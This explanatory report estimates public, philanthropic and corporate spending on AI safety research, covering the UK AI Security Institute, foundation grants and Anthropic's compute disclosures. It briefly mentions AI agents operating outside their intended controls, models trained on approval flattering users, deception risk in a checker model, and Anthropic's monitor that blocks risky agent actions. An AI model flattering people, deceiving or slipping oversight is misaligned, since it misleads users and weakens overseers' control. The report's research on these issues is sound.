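Congress has not yet decided whether to provide the money. Until it does, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the government is operating under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate of spending. House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the president requested, but the June budget update doesn't list CAISI's share.

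CAISI's legal position is also unsettled. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close or redirect the centre, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluations of advanced models in 2027 if it receives the requested increase, and four if it doesn't.

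## What do other governments spend on AI safety research?

The UK government plans to spend £60 million a year, or about $80 million, on its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. That is at least five times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart. The UK amount is roughly 12% of British public spending on AI research, though the share could be from 8% to 20% depending on what counts as AI research.

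The comparison below covers only the UK, which may not be typical. Canada and Australia also have AI safety institutes and have joined a British-led research fund, but the fund's award announcement gives no sum for either country. The comparison also leaves out spending by the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China.

### New money and old money

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In June 2025 the government announced £240 million for it as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) breaks this down into £60 million a year for four years from April 2026, a small cut from the £66 million the institute had for the year ending March 2026. The money is meant "to maintain current operations", according to a footnote.

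The next announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), promised the institute £120 million of new money in October, but didn't say over how many years. If the institute spends it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

The £120 million was part of a larger package, most of which isn't for AI safety research. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total at more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". It includes £165 million for biosecurity, much of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £60 million for a "cyber shield" that will use AI against hackers. These projects may well make people safer, but they do little to prevent AI systems themselves from misbehaving.

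The new National Agentic Security Unit comes closer to safety research. It will receive £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, though much of its work will probably be monitoring rather than research. Even if all of its funding counted as safety research, the unit and the institute together would account for less than a quarter of the package.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also support the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million, twice what the government is spending on it. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that this support is resources and services, such as credits for using the companies' models, rather than cash. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they aren't government spending.

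### Research, testing and grants

DSIT's budget plan lists the institute's budget as a single line, so it doesn't separate research from testing or administration. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software that other organisations use to run their own tests.

The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, funded research into what could go wrong as hospitals, financial markets and transport systems come to depend on AI. It supported 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

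The £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. It pays for research on subjects including misuse and protecting AI systems from manipulation. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks for proposals that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because applicants have every reason to say they need the money.

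The third and largest scheme is the Alignment Project, at £27 million. The three schemes total at most £36 million, some of it private money. The institute's budgets for 2025/26 and 2026/27 add up to £126 million, so grants would have taken up less than a third of that even if the institute had paid for all of them itself in those two years. Most of the budget must therefore go to the institute's own staff, computing and overheads.

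The table gives these sums in dollars a year. It uses the exchange rate from October 2026, when Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put £120 million at $161 million. The government didn't say how many years the October money would cover, so the table spreads it over an assumed three years. It spreads each grant scheme over an assumed two years.

| UK funding | Published sum | Type | Approximate dollars a year |
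|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | Annual budget | $89 million |
| AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Annual budget | $80 million |
| October 2026 addition | £120 million | New, period not stated | $54 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | New, period not stated | $18 million |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | One-off grants | $18 million |
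| Challenge Fund | £5 million | One-off grants | $3 million |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | One-off grants | Up to $3 million |

The rows shouldn't be added together, because the institute probably pays for much of the grant money out of its annual budget.

### Safety research elsewhere in the UK budget

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research much as DARPA does in the US, has a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's researchers include experts in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification), according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme is clearly safety research, and the institute's budget doesn't include it.

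DSIT gives ARIA £220 million for 2026/27 but doesn't break the money down by programme. If Safeguarded AI received between 5% and 10% of that, for example, the British total would rise by £11 million to £22 million. ARIA's budget is due to reach £400 million by 2029/30, so the programme could grow.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, probably supports some safety research as well. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities in its AI strategy, but UKRI gives no spending figure for it. The priority also covers more than safety. One existing scheme, for example, places researchers in government departments to work on subjects from AI safety to intellectual property.

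### A fund shared with companies and other governments

Unlike most government grant programmes, the Alignment Project gets money from companies, foundations and other governments as well as the institute. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £12 million that the fund gained in its second announcement.

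The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Subtracting OpenAI's contribution leaves £21.4 million. The public share must be less than that, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail to calculate it. UKRI and ARIA also contributed, so adding the whole fund to those agencies' budgets would count some public money twice.

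Researchers apply once to the whole coalition. The institute assessed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Sixty projects received money, fewer than one in 13 applications. The average award was about £450,000, more than twice the maximum from either of the institute's other schemes.

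The UK AI Security Institute funds projects that few ordinary computer science programmes would. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible to reduce the risk of deception. In another project, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including whether developers should make a system forget some of what it has seen.

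The main advantage of sharing the cost is that public money goes further. Companies can also supply computing power that few universities could afford, and the institute's own alignment researchers advise the grant holders. But OpenAI's £5.6 million adds that much to safety research only if OpenAI wouldn't have spent it on similar work anyway. AI companies also have an obvious conflict of interest when they help pay for research into the dangers of their products. This is less worrying because a government institute, rather than the companies, chooses the projects.

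It is too early to judge the research. The institute has reported awards and applications, which show that many researchers want this kind of funding but not whether the projects have made any AI system safer.

The fund may also be temporary. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it said applications for another round would open in summer 2026. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. A pooled fund could be less stable than an ordinary line in a department's budget because it depends on many organisations agreeing to pay again.

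### The UK's share compared with the US

There is no official total for British public spending on AI research, so safety's share can only be estimated. The best starting point is UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, which lists £244 million aimed specifically at AI in 2026/27. Adding the institute's £60 million budget gives £304 million, of which the institute's share is about 20%.

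That share is probably too high, because UKRI also funds AI research through its general grants. In the US, agencies identified about 43% of federal AI research within other subjects. If the same were true of UKRI, its AI spending would be about £427 million and the institute's share would be 12%. Including the £240 million that UKRI plans to spend on large-scale computing would lower the share to 8%, but that is probably too low, because scientists in every field will use those machines.

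The share would have fallen quickly without the October money. UKRI plans to more than double its targeted AI spending, to £524 million in 2029/30. On the same assumption about general grants, a flat £60 million for the institute would have been 6% of the total by then. An extra £40 million a year would raise the share to about 10%.

The visible American safety programmes receive less than 1% of federal AI research money. The UK appears to devote about 15 times as large a share to safety, but much of that gap comes from differences in what each figure includes.

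The American total includes the Defense and Energy Departments, which do a great deal of AI research, while the British figure covers only UKRI and the institute. The closest American match is NSF, NIST and NIH combined, with NIH included because UKRI contains the Medical Research Council. Those three agencies had about $2.2 billion for AI in FY2025, and the visible safety programmes received up to $35 million a year, or about 1.6% of that. This comparison reduces the gap from 15 times to about eight.

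Counting all of NIST's AI measurement work as safety narrows the gap further, to a little over three times. It brings the American programmes to about $80 million, or nearly 4% of the three agencies' AI money. The UK spends almost exactly the same amount on its institute, though its economy is much smaller.

A narrower definition would lower the British figure most, because nearly all of it is one institute's budget, some of which pays for administration and for measuring what models can do. The institute's focus has also shifted. When the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, the technology secretary wrote to Parliament that the new name better reflected its work on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). Preventing misuse counts as safety on most definitions, but it isn't alignment. If only half of each institute's budget were safety research, the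 British share would be about 6% and the American share a little over 1%.

Both figures also leave out relevant work, such as Safeguarded AI in the UK and DARPA's programmes in the US. The UK seems to spend a larger share of its public AI research money on safety than the US does, but the true ratio is more likely to be between three and eight than 15.

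## What do companies and foundations spend on AI safety research?

Foundations gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give well over $1 billion in 2026, but less than half of that seems to pay for research. The leading AI companies may spend more on safety research than the foundations do. None seems to publish a total, and an outside estimate for one company can grow tenfold when it includes computing costs.

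### What foundations give

Foundations' spending is easier to count because most of the large funders list their grants or announce their plans. The biggest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its public lists for 2025 include 226 grants related to AI safety, worth about $400 million.

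The table gives approximate totals in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come mostly from published grants and funders' statements, while the 2026 figures include several guesses made mid-year.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 |
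| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | Various | 29 | 63 |
| **Total** | | **554** | **1,793** |

Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, and both Tallinn and Moskovitz are putting money into a new fund called Lightcone Commons. Leaving out the five smaller funds that pass on other donors' money would only lower the totals to about $535 million and $1.75 billion.

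There is also some overlap with government programmes. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for example.

The guesses for 2026 are a bigger problem. Longview's published total rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the table doubles that to get about $350 million. This will be too high if a few donors made unusually large gifts early in the year.

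Spending by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is even harder to predict. In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion over the following year across all its causes, including medical research and the economic effects of AI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The table is based on the assumption that a quarter will go to what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation had only about two staff for this work in mid-2026, so it may not spend $250 million on it in a year.

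On the other hand, the figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out any grants it doesn't list publicly. It gave away around $1 billion for all causes in 2025, so the true AI safety figure could be well above $400 million.

### How much of it pays for research?

Foundations also fund policy institutes, fellowships and training courses, which may well reduce the risks from AI but aren't research on making AI systems safer.

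About $764 million of AI safety grants since 2005, including some from governments, have a recorded purpose. About 43% of that money went to field-building, which means training, fellowships, and funds that make smaller grants. Some of the field-building money came from the British government, and without it the share could be as low as 28%. Much of the rest went to policy work. In 2023, technical safety research received $24.6 million in itemised grants, compared with $18.4 million for policy work.

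If foundations still divide their money in roughly these proportions, 33% to 41% of it goes to technical research, or about $175 million to $220 million in 2025 and $575 million to $725 million in 2026. These estimates are rough because the proportions come mostly from years when the field was much smaller. A funder trying to give away $1 billion may divide it differently, especially if skilled researchers are scarcer than money.

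### How philanthropy grew

People in the field informally estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, were spending about $40 million a year.

The 2017 estimate probably leaves out the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, for general support in March of that year. It is debatable whether this grant counts as spending on AI safety research, but including it could more than quadruple the total for the year.

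Growth since then has been uneven. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to give the money back. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025 was nearly nine times as much, and more than the $336 million Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in total up to about 2024.

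Part of the ninefold rise may come from a change in which grants are counted. The 2025 figure includes a fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of its grants may have little to do with AI. But this change alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The field still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which provided about 72% of the 2025 total and would provide about 56% of the 2026 total if the forecasts are right. The OpenAI Foundation would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but its wealth depends on the value of a leading AI company.

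### What companies disclose

Anthropic has published more about its finances than most AI companies because it had to before selling shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call its October 2026 filing the first largely audited look at a leading AI company's finances. They expect it to set a precedent for competitors that want to go public.

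Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This makes safety part of the company's legal duties but doesn't commit it to spending any particular amount on safety.

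Anthropic's largest research-related expense is computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than double the quarterly average for the first half. In all of 2023 it was $433 million. None of the expenses that EconoTimes lists from the filing is for safety research.

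These sums cover more than R&D, because Anthropic also needs computing to answer its customers' requests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that compute and infrastructure cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. A company could lower that ratio by doing less research per dollar of sales, serving customers more cheaply, or both.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research and development used about twice as much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents computing allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

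A single week is a small sample. If Anthropic was training a very large model that week, the safety share would have been lower than usual even if its safety researchers had all the computing they wanted. Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the percentage doesn't measure its total safety effort. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported this caveat in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

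No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, report their R&D expenses to shareholders, but those totals cover everything the companies develop, from phones to virtual-reality headsets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating from outside how much computing five leading developers use for AI R&D and how much they use to run finished models. Such estimates can help measure total AI R&D, but calculating safety's share also requires knowing how much of that R&D is for safety.

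Companies' grants to outside researchers are easier to find and much smaller. In October 2023 an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million safety fund. OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants two months later. At its third-quarter 2026 spending rate, Anthropic pays that much for computing in a little over two hours.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

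In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to work on the problem and gave it four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's computing budget never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

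OpenAI later wrote that it had promised the computing to AI safety work in general, rather than to that team. If so, safety work by other teams would count too, and the reports about Superalignment wouldn't be enough to show that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figures showing that it kept the promise.

Quartz reported that one person told Fortune OpenAI also never made clear whether its promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years.

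Even under the more generous version, the promised computing would quickly have become a small share of OpenAI's total, because OpenAI promised a share of only what it had in 2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold each year. Suppose its capacity grows at the same rate, starting from one unit in July 2023. By July 2026 it would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 units, and OpenAI could keep its promise in full by devoting 0.2 units, or about 0.7% of the total, to the problem. At 5% a year, the share would be about 0.2%.

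The number of people working on safety can change quickly too. By August 2024, at least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left OpenAI's work on the dangers of future AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the group. An estimate of OpenAI's safety spending based on its staff count at the start of 2024 would have been too high by the end of the year.

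### Estimating a company's spending from outside

Most outside estimates start with staff. The usual method multiplies the number of safety researchers by their average salary, and then by a factor for benefits, offices and other costs. To include computing, an analyst adds safety's share of the company's R&D computing:

safety spending = (safety staff × salary × overhead factor) + (R&D computing cost × safety's share)

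The overhead factor comes from non-profits that publish their accounts. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety, so a factor of about two is reasonable. An estimate from a few years ago applied this method to DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture. It assumed that each had between five and 40 safety researchers, at a total cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per researcher. The estimate for all four companies together was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

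That estimate had no separate term for computing, which now makes a large difference. If Anthropic had 200 safety researchers in the third quarter of 2026, each costing $600,000 a year, its safety staff cost $120 million a year. Its computing costs were running at close to $40 billion a year. If half of that was for R&D and safety work used 6% of that half, safety computing cost $1.2 billion a year. The total would then be $1.32 billion, or 11 times the estimate based on staff alone.

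The number of staff and the half are assumptions, not reported figures. The table shows how the result changes with different ones.

| Safety staff | R&D's share of computing | Safety's share of R&D computing | Staff cost | Computing cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Not counted | Not counted | $120 million | $0 | $120 million |
| 200 | 50% | 6% | $120 million | $1,200 million | $1,320 million |
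| 400 | 50% | 6% | $240 million | $1,200 million | $1,440 million |
| 200 | 25% | 6% | $120 million | $600 million | $720 million |
| 200 | 75% | 6% | $120 million | $1,800 million | $1,920 million |
| 200 | 50% | 2% | $120 million | $400 million | $520 million |

Doubling the number of researchers raises the total by only 9%, so counting them isn't worth much effort. Safety's share of computing affects the total far more, and the only public evidence for it is one company's estimate for one week. The example also assumes that computing for research costs as much per unit as computing for customers, which may not be true.

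Staff counts will probably become an even worse guide to spending as AI does more of the research, because the cost of experiments that people would once have run moves from salaries to computing. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网.

Even so, the example suggests that companies spend more on safety research than their published grants show. If its assumptions are roughly right, Anthropic alone is spending about twice as much on safety research as all the foundations in the earlier table combined will in 2026.

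### Safety work that is also product work

The largest uncertainty in any such estimate is what the company counts as safety. NSF grants raise the same problem, but it is worse for companies because they publish no project abstracts and almost everything they do is meant to improve a product.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind that people prefer. Researchers who worried about AI safety developed the technique to make AI systems do what people want. It also made chatbots much more pleasant to use, and it is now a standard part of building them. A company could reasonably have called this work safety research in 2017, but if it still did so today, it could count a large part of its ordinary product development as safety research. The technique has also created a new safety problem,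 since models trained on people's approval tend to flatter them.

Monitoring is just as hard to classify. Anthropic checks what its AI agents are about to do and blocks actions that look dangerous. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and people see about 50 of them. Inventing such a system is clearly safety research, but running it every day is closer to the work of a security department. Even so, running it probably prevents more harm in the short term than many research papers do.

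As with self-driving cars, some of this work has commercial value. Investors have put about $268 million into AI safety start-ups, including firms that test models or study their inner workings, and presumably expect customers to pay for the results. The totals above exclude this investment, but it suggests that companies would continue some of their safety spending even if they cared only about profit.

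## What share of all AI research spending goes to safety?

Safety research probably receives between 1% and 7% of what leading AI companies, foundations and the US and British governments spend on AI research. A reasonable middle estimate is about 3.5%. Companies do almost all of the spending and disclose little about it, so the range depends mostly on assumptions about five firms and very little on government budgets.

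### The federal share

The FAS study gives three possible shares for federal money, depending on what counts as safety. The table's government-wide estimates are each share multiplied by the roughly $3.3 billion that CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a think-tank article, gives for non-defence AI research in FY2025.

| What counts | Share | Share of what | Applied to $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
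| Dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI | $20 million ÷ $800 million = 2.5% | All of NSF's AI research | $83 million |
| Grants mainly for robustness and safety | 6% | AI research in NSF's computing directorate | $198 million |
| Grants mainly for any kind of trustworthy AI | 10% to 15% | AI research in NSF's computing directorate | $330 million to $495 million |

The last column is weak evidence because it applies the safety share from NSF's computing directorate to all non-defence AI spending. The directorate had $342.2 million for AI in FY2024, which was 11% of that spending. More than a third of the spending belongs to NIH, which has little reason to study AI failures that don't affect medicine. If robustness and safety received 6% of the directorate's AI money but only 1% of everyone else's, they would have received about $48 million in FY2024, roughly a quarter of the extrapolated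 figure. FAS suggested that later studies could look at other agencies, but it didn't apply its own percentages to them.

The 2.5% figure is easier to check because dedicated programmes have names and budgets. NSF's programmes and CAISI together come to about $35 million a year, less than half of the $83 million in the table.

### Why $109 billion is the wrong denominator

The usual denominator for private money is $109 billion, which is US private investment in AI in 2024. CSIS compares it with the $3.3 billion of federal research money. *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025), written by the think tank CNAS to advise the White House, cites the same figure to show that private capital drives AI research and development.

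But only part of that investment pays for research, and money that a start-up keeps for three years still counts in the year it arrives. The figure also leaves out AI research that companies like Google pay for out of their own revenue. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out. The figure also covers only one country, while estimates of safety spending usually cover the world.

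A better denominator is what AI developers spend on research. Computing is probably the largest part of that, and Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that, $20 billion, was for R&D, and five leading developers spent the same amount on average, their research computing would total $100 billion a year. The total would be $50 billion if R&D were a quarter of computing, and $150 billion if it were three quarters.

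The middle figure happens to be close to $109 billion, but it measures something different and is for a date two years later. If Anthropic's computing costs quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, in line with their usual growth, they were about $1.7 billion in 2024, less than a twentieth of the current rate.

### Three estimates for the whole field

The table combines these denominators with the safety spending of companies, foundations and governments, at annual rates for 2026.

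| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' R&D computing | $150 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Safety's share of that computing | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Companies' safety spending | $1,500 million | $3,000 million | $3,000 million |
| Foundations' grants for technical research | $575 million | $650 million | $725 million |
| Government safety programmes | $75 million | $115 million | $335 million |
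| **All safety research** | **$2,150 million** | **$3,765 million** | **$4,060 million** |
| **All AI research** | **$155.6 billion** | **$105.7 billion** | **$55.7 billion** |
| **Safety's share** | **1.4%** | **3.6%** | **7.3%** |

The five companies would average 3% if two were at 6% and the other three at 1%. The 6% is Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026, and the 1% is the low end of what the New Yorker reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

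For government funding, the middle case adds the $35 million of visible American programmes to the UK AI Security Institute's $80 million budget. The low case counts only half of the institute's budget as safety research. The high case is generous, since it uses the doubtful $200 million extrapolation for the US and adds the institute's October funding. The row for all AI research combines the companies' spending on computing, about $5 billion of American and British public funding, and the foundations' grants.

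The table leaves out salaries, which matter less than computing, and every company outside the five. Leaving out the other companies probably makes all three shares too high, because few smaller firms have a safety team, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of academic papers, found that Chinese researchers are less prominent in safety than in AI research generally.

A count of researchers also suggests that the middle case is too high. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 full-time technical safety researchers. At $300,000 to $600,000 each, they would cost between $186 million and $372 million a year. The middle case works out to about $6 million per researcher, which is believable only if most of the money goes to computing or the field has grown a lot since 2025.

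In the middle case, companies provide 80% of the safety money and about 95% of all AI research spending. If governments doubled their spending on safety programmes, safety's share of the total would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Where the popular ratios come from

Most commonly quoted ratios are much more alarming than these estimates. The most extreme is $1 spent on AI safety worldwide for every $10,000 spent on making AI more powerful. Its original source is unclear, but dividing $100 billion of AI investment by about $10 million of public-sector safety research gives the same ratio. That calculation compares nearly all AI investment with only a small part of safety spending.

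EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, estimates global spending on safety research at $250 million to $400 million a year, which would change the ratio to between 1 to 250 and 1 to 400. The wiki isn't very reliable either. It lists Open Philanthropy's safety spending as about $10 million a year, but the foundation spent about $46 million in 2023. Another of its pages, EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, uses a ratio of 1 to 100.

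Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, puts the ratio at 1 to 2,000. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of one of Harris's podcast interviews, credits the number to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell may well have said it somewhere, but it isn't in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI risk. The statement says instead that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in three months to build AI that matches or exceeds people at everything, about ten times NSF's entire budget for the same period. But NSF's budget pays for astronomy and Antarctic ships as well as computer science, so this comparison can't be the basis for a safety ratio.

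Founders Pledge, which advises donors, uses a ratio of 1 to 250 for spending on AI safety versus capabilities. The figure comes from a 2024 report by Tom Barnes, who discussed this spending in the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*.

One way to test these ratios is to ask how much safety spending each would allow if AI research cost $100 billion a year.

| Popular ratio | As a percentage | Safety spending it allows |
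|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | $10 million |
| 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% | $50 million |
| 1 to 250 | 0.4% | $400 million |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | $1 billion |

Foundations alone gave roughly $175 million to $220 million to technical safety research in 2025. For a ratio of 1 to 10,000 to be right, the world would have had to spend at least $1.75 trillion on AI research that year, which is absurd. A ratio of 1 to 2,000 would require at least $350 billion, which is very unlikely. The Founders Pledge ratio is more plausible. It is below the low case for 2026, but it predates most of the recent growth in foundation funding.

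The claim that safety gets "1 to 3%" has a much better source, but the figure is a share of publications, not spending. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety, citing two analyses of academic papers. One was *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want). The other was an online database from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University. Quoting the figure as a share of spending changes its meaning, even if the result is plausible.

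### Publications as an independent check

Publication counts are still useful as a check, because they don't depend on guesses about companies' computing. There is no widely accepted definition of AI safety research, so ETO wrote its own, a very broad one that includes security. It then trained a machine-learning model to recognise articles that fit and ran the model on a database of hundreds of millions of academic articles. The count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, and the model sometimes includes articles that aren't about safety.

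According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of AI research. For 2018 to 2023, ETO counted about 45,000, still about 2% because the rest of AI research had grown too.

Newer data imply a share closer to 3%. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, 21% of the total, so there were about 11,829 ÷ 0.21, or 56,000, safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10% of all AI research, so there were about 2 million AI articles. Dividing 56,000 by 2 million gives 2.8%.

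This may not be a real increase. The earlier data imply about 13,500 safety articles with American authors, so the number fell by more than a tenth when ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024. That is hard to believe, because there was far more AI research in 2024. ETO had revised its data on authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields, so the two sets of figures probably aren't comparable.

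At three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. A language model classified nearly 56,000 papers by their titles and abstracts. It put fairness and truthfulness in separate categories, so its definition of safety was narrower than ETO's. Safety's share is still higher than in ETO's data, probably because the conferences publish research on AI itself, while ETO's total also includes studies that apply AI, such as hospital studies that use it to read scans.

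The publication shares, from 2% to 8%, are close to the range from spending. This is mildly reassuring, but papers and dollars measure different things. A theoretical paper may take one graduate student a summer, while a company can spend billions of dollars training a model and publish a single report about it. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a count of papers from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that the number of publications may have little to do with the effort behind them. A company that publishes its safety research but keeps its capabilities research secret will look more concerned about safety than it is.

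### Should a third of research budgets go to safety?

The best-known target for safety's share is one third. Bengio, Hinton and others first proposed it in October 2023, in an early version of a paper released shortly before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to VentureBeat, they addressed it to companies and governments. In the final version, which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use.

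Their broad definition includes robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and defending against cyberattacks that use AI. The closest federal comparison is therefore the 10% to 15% for trustworthy AI in NSF's computing directorate, a share that would have had to more than double to reach the target. For the whole field, a third of the middle estimate would be about $35 billion a year, more than nine times what safety research gets now.

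Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to funding for capabilities, which is true only if about another third goes to something else, such as applications. The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reports that the two lead authors had previously argued for more, with a ratio as high as one to one.

The case for a large increase is that safety problems probably won't be solved without dedicated work. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can make AI more capable by training bigger models with more computing power, but that the same approach won't make it safe. They also worry that a careful developer will fall behind competitors who take more risks. Spending a fixed share of research budgets on safety would reduce this problem if every company did it, because complying wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage. The amount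 would also grow with research budgets, unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

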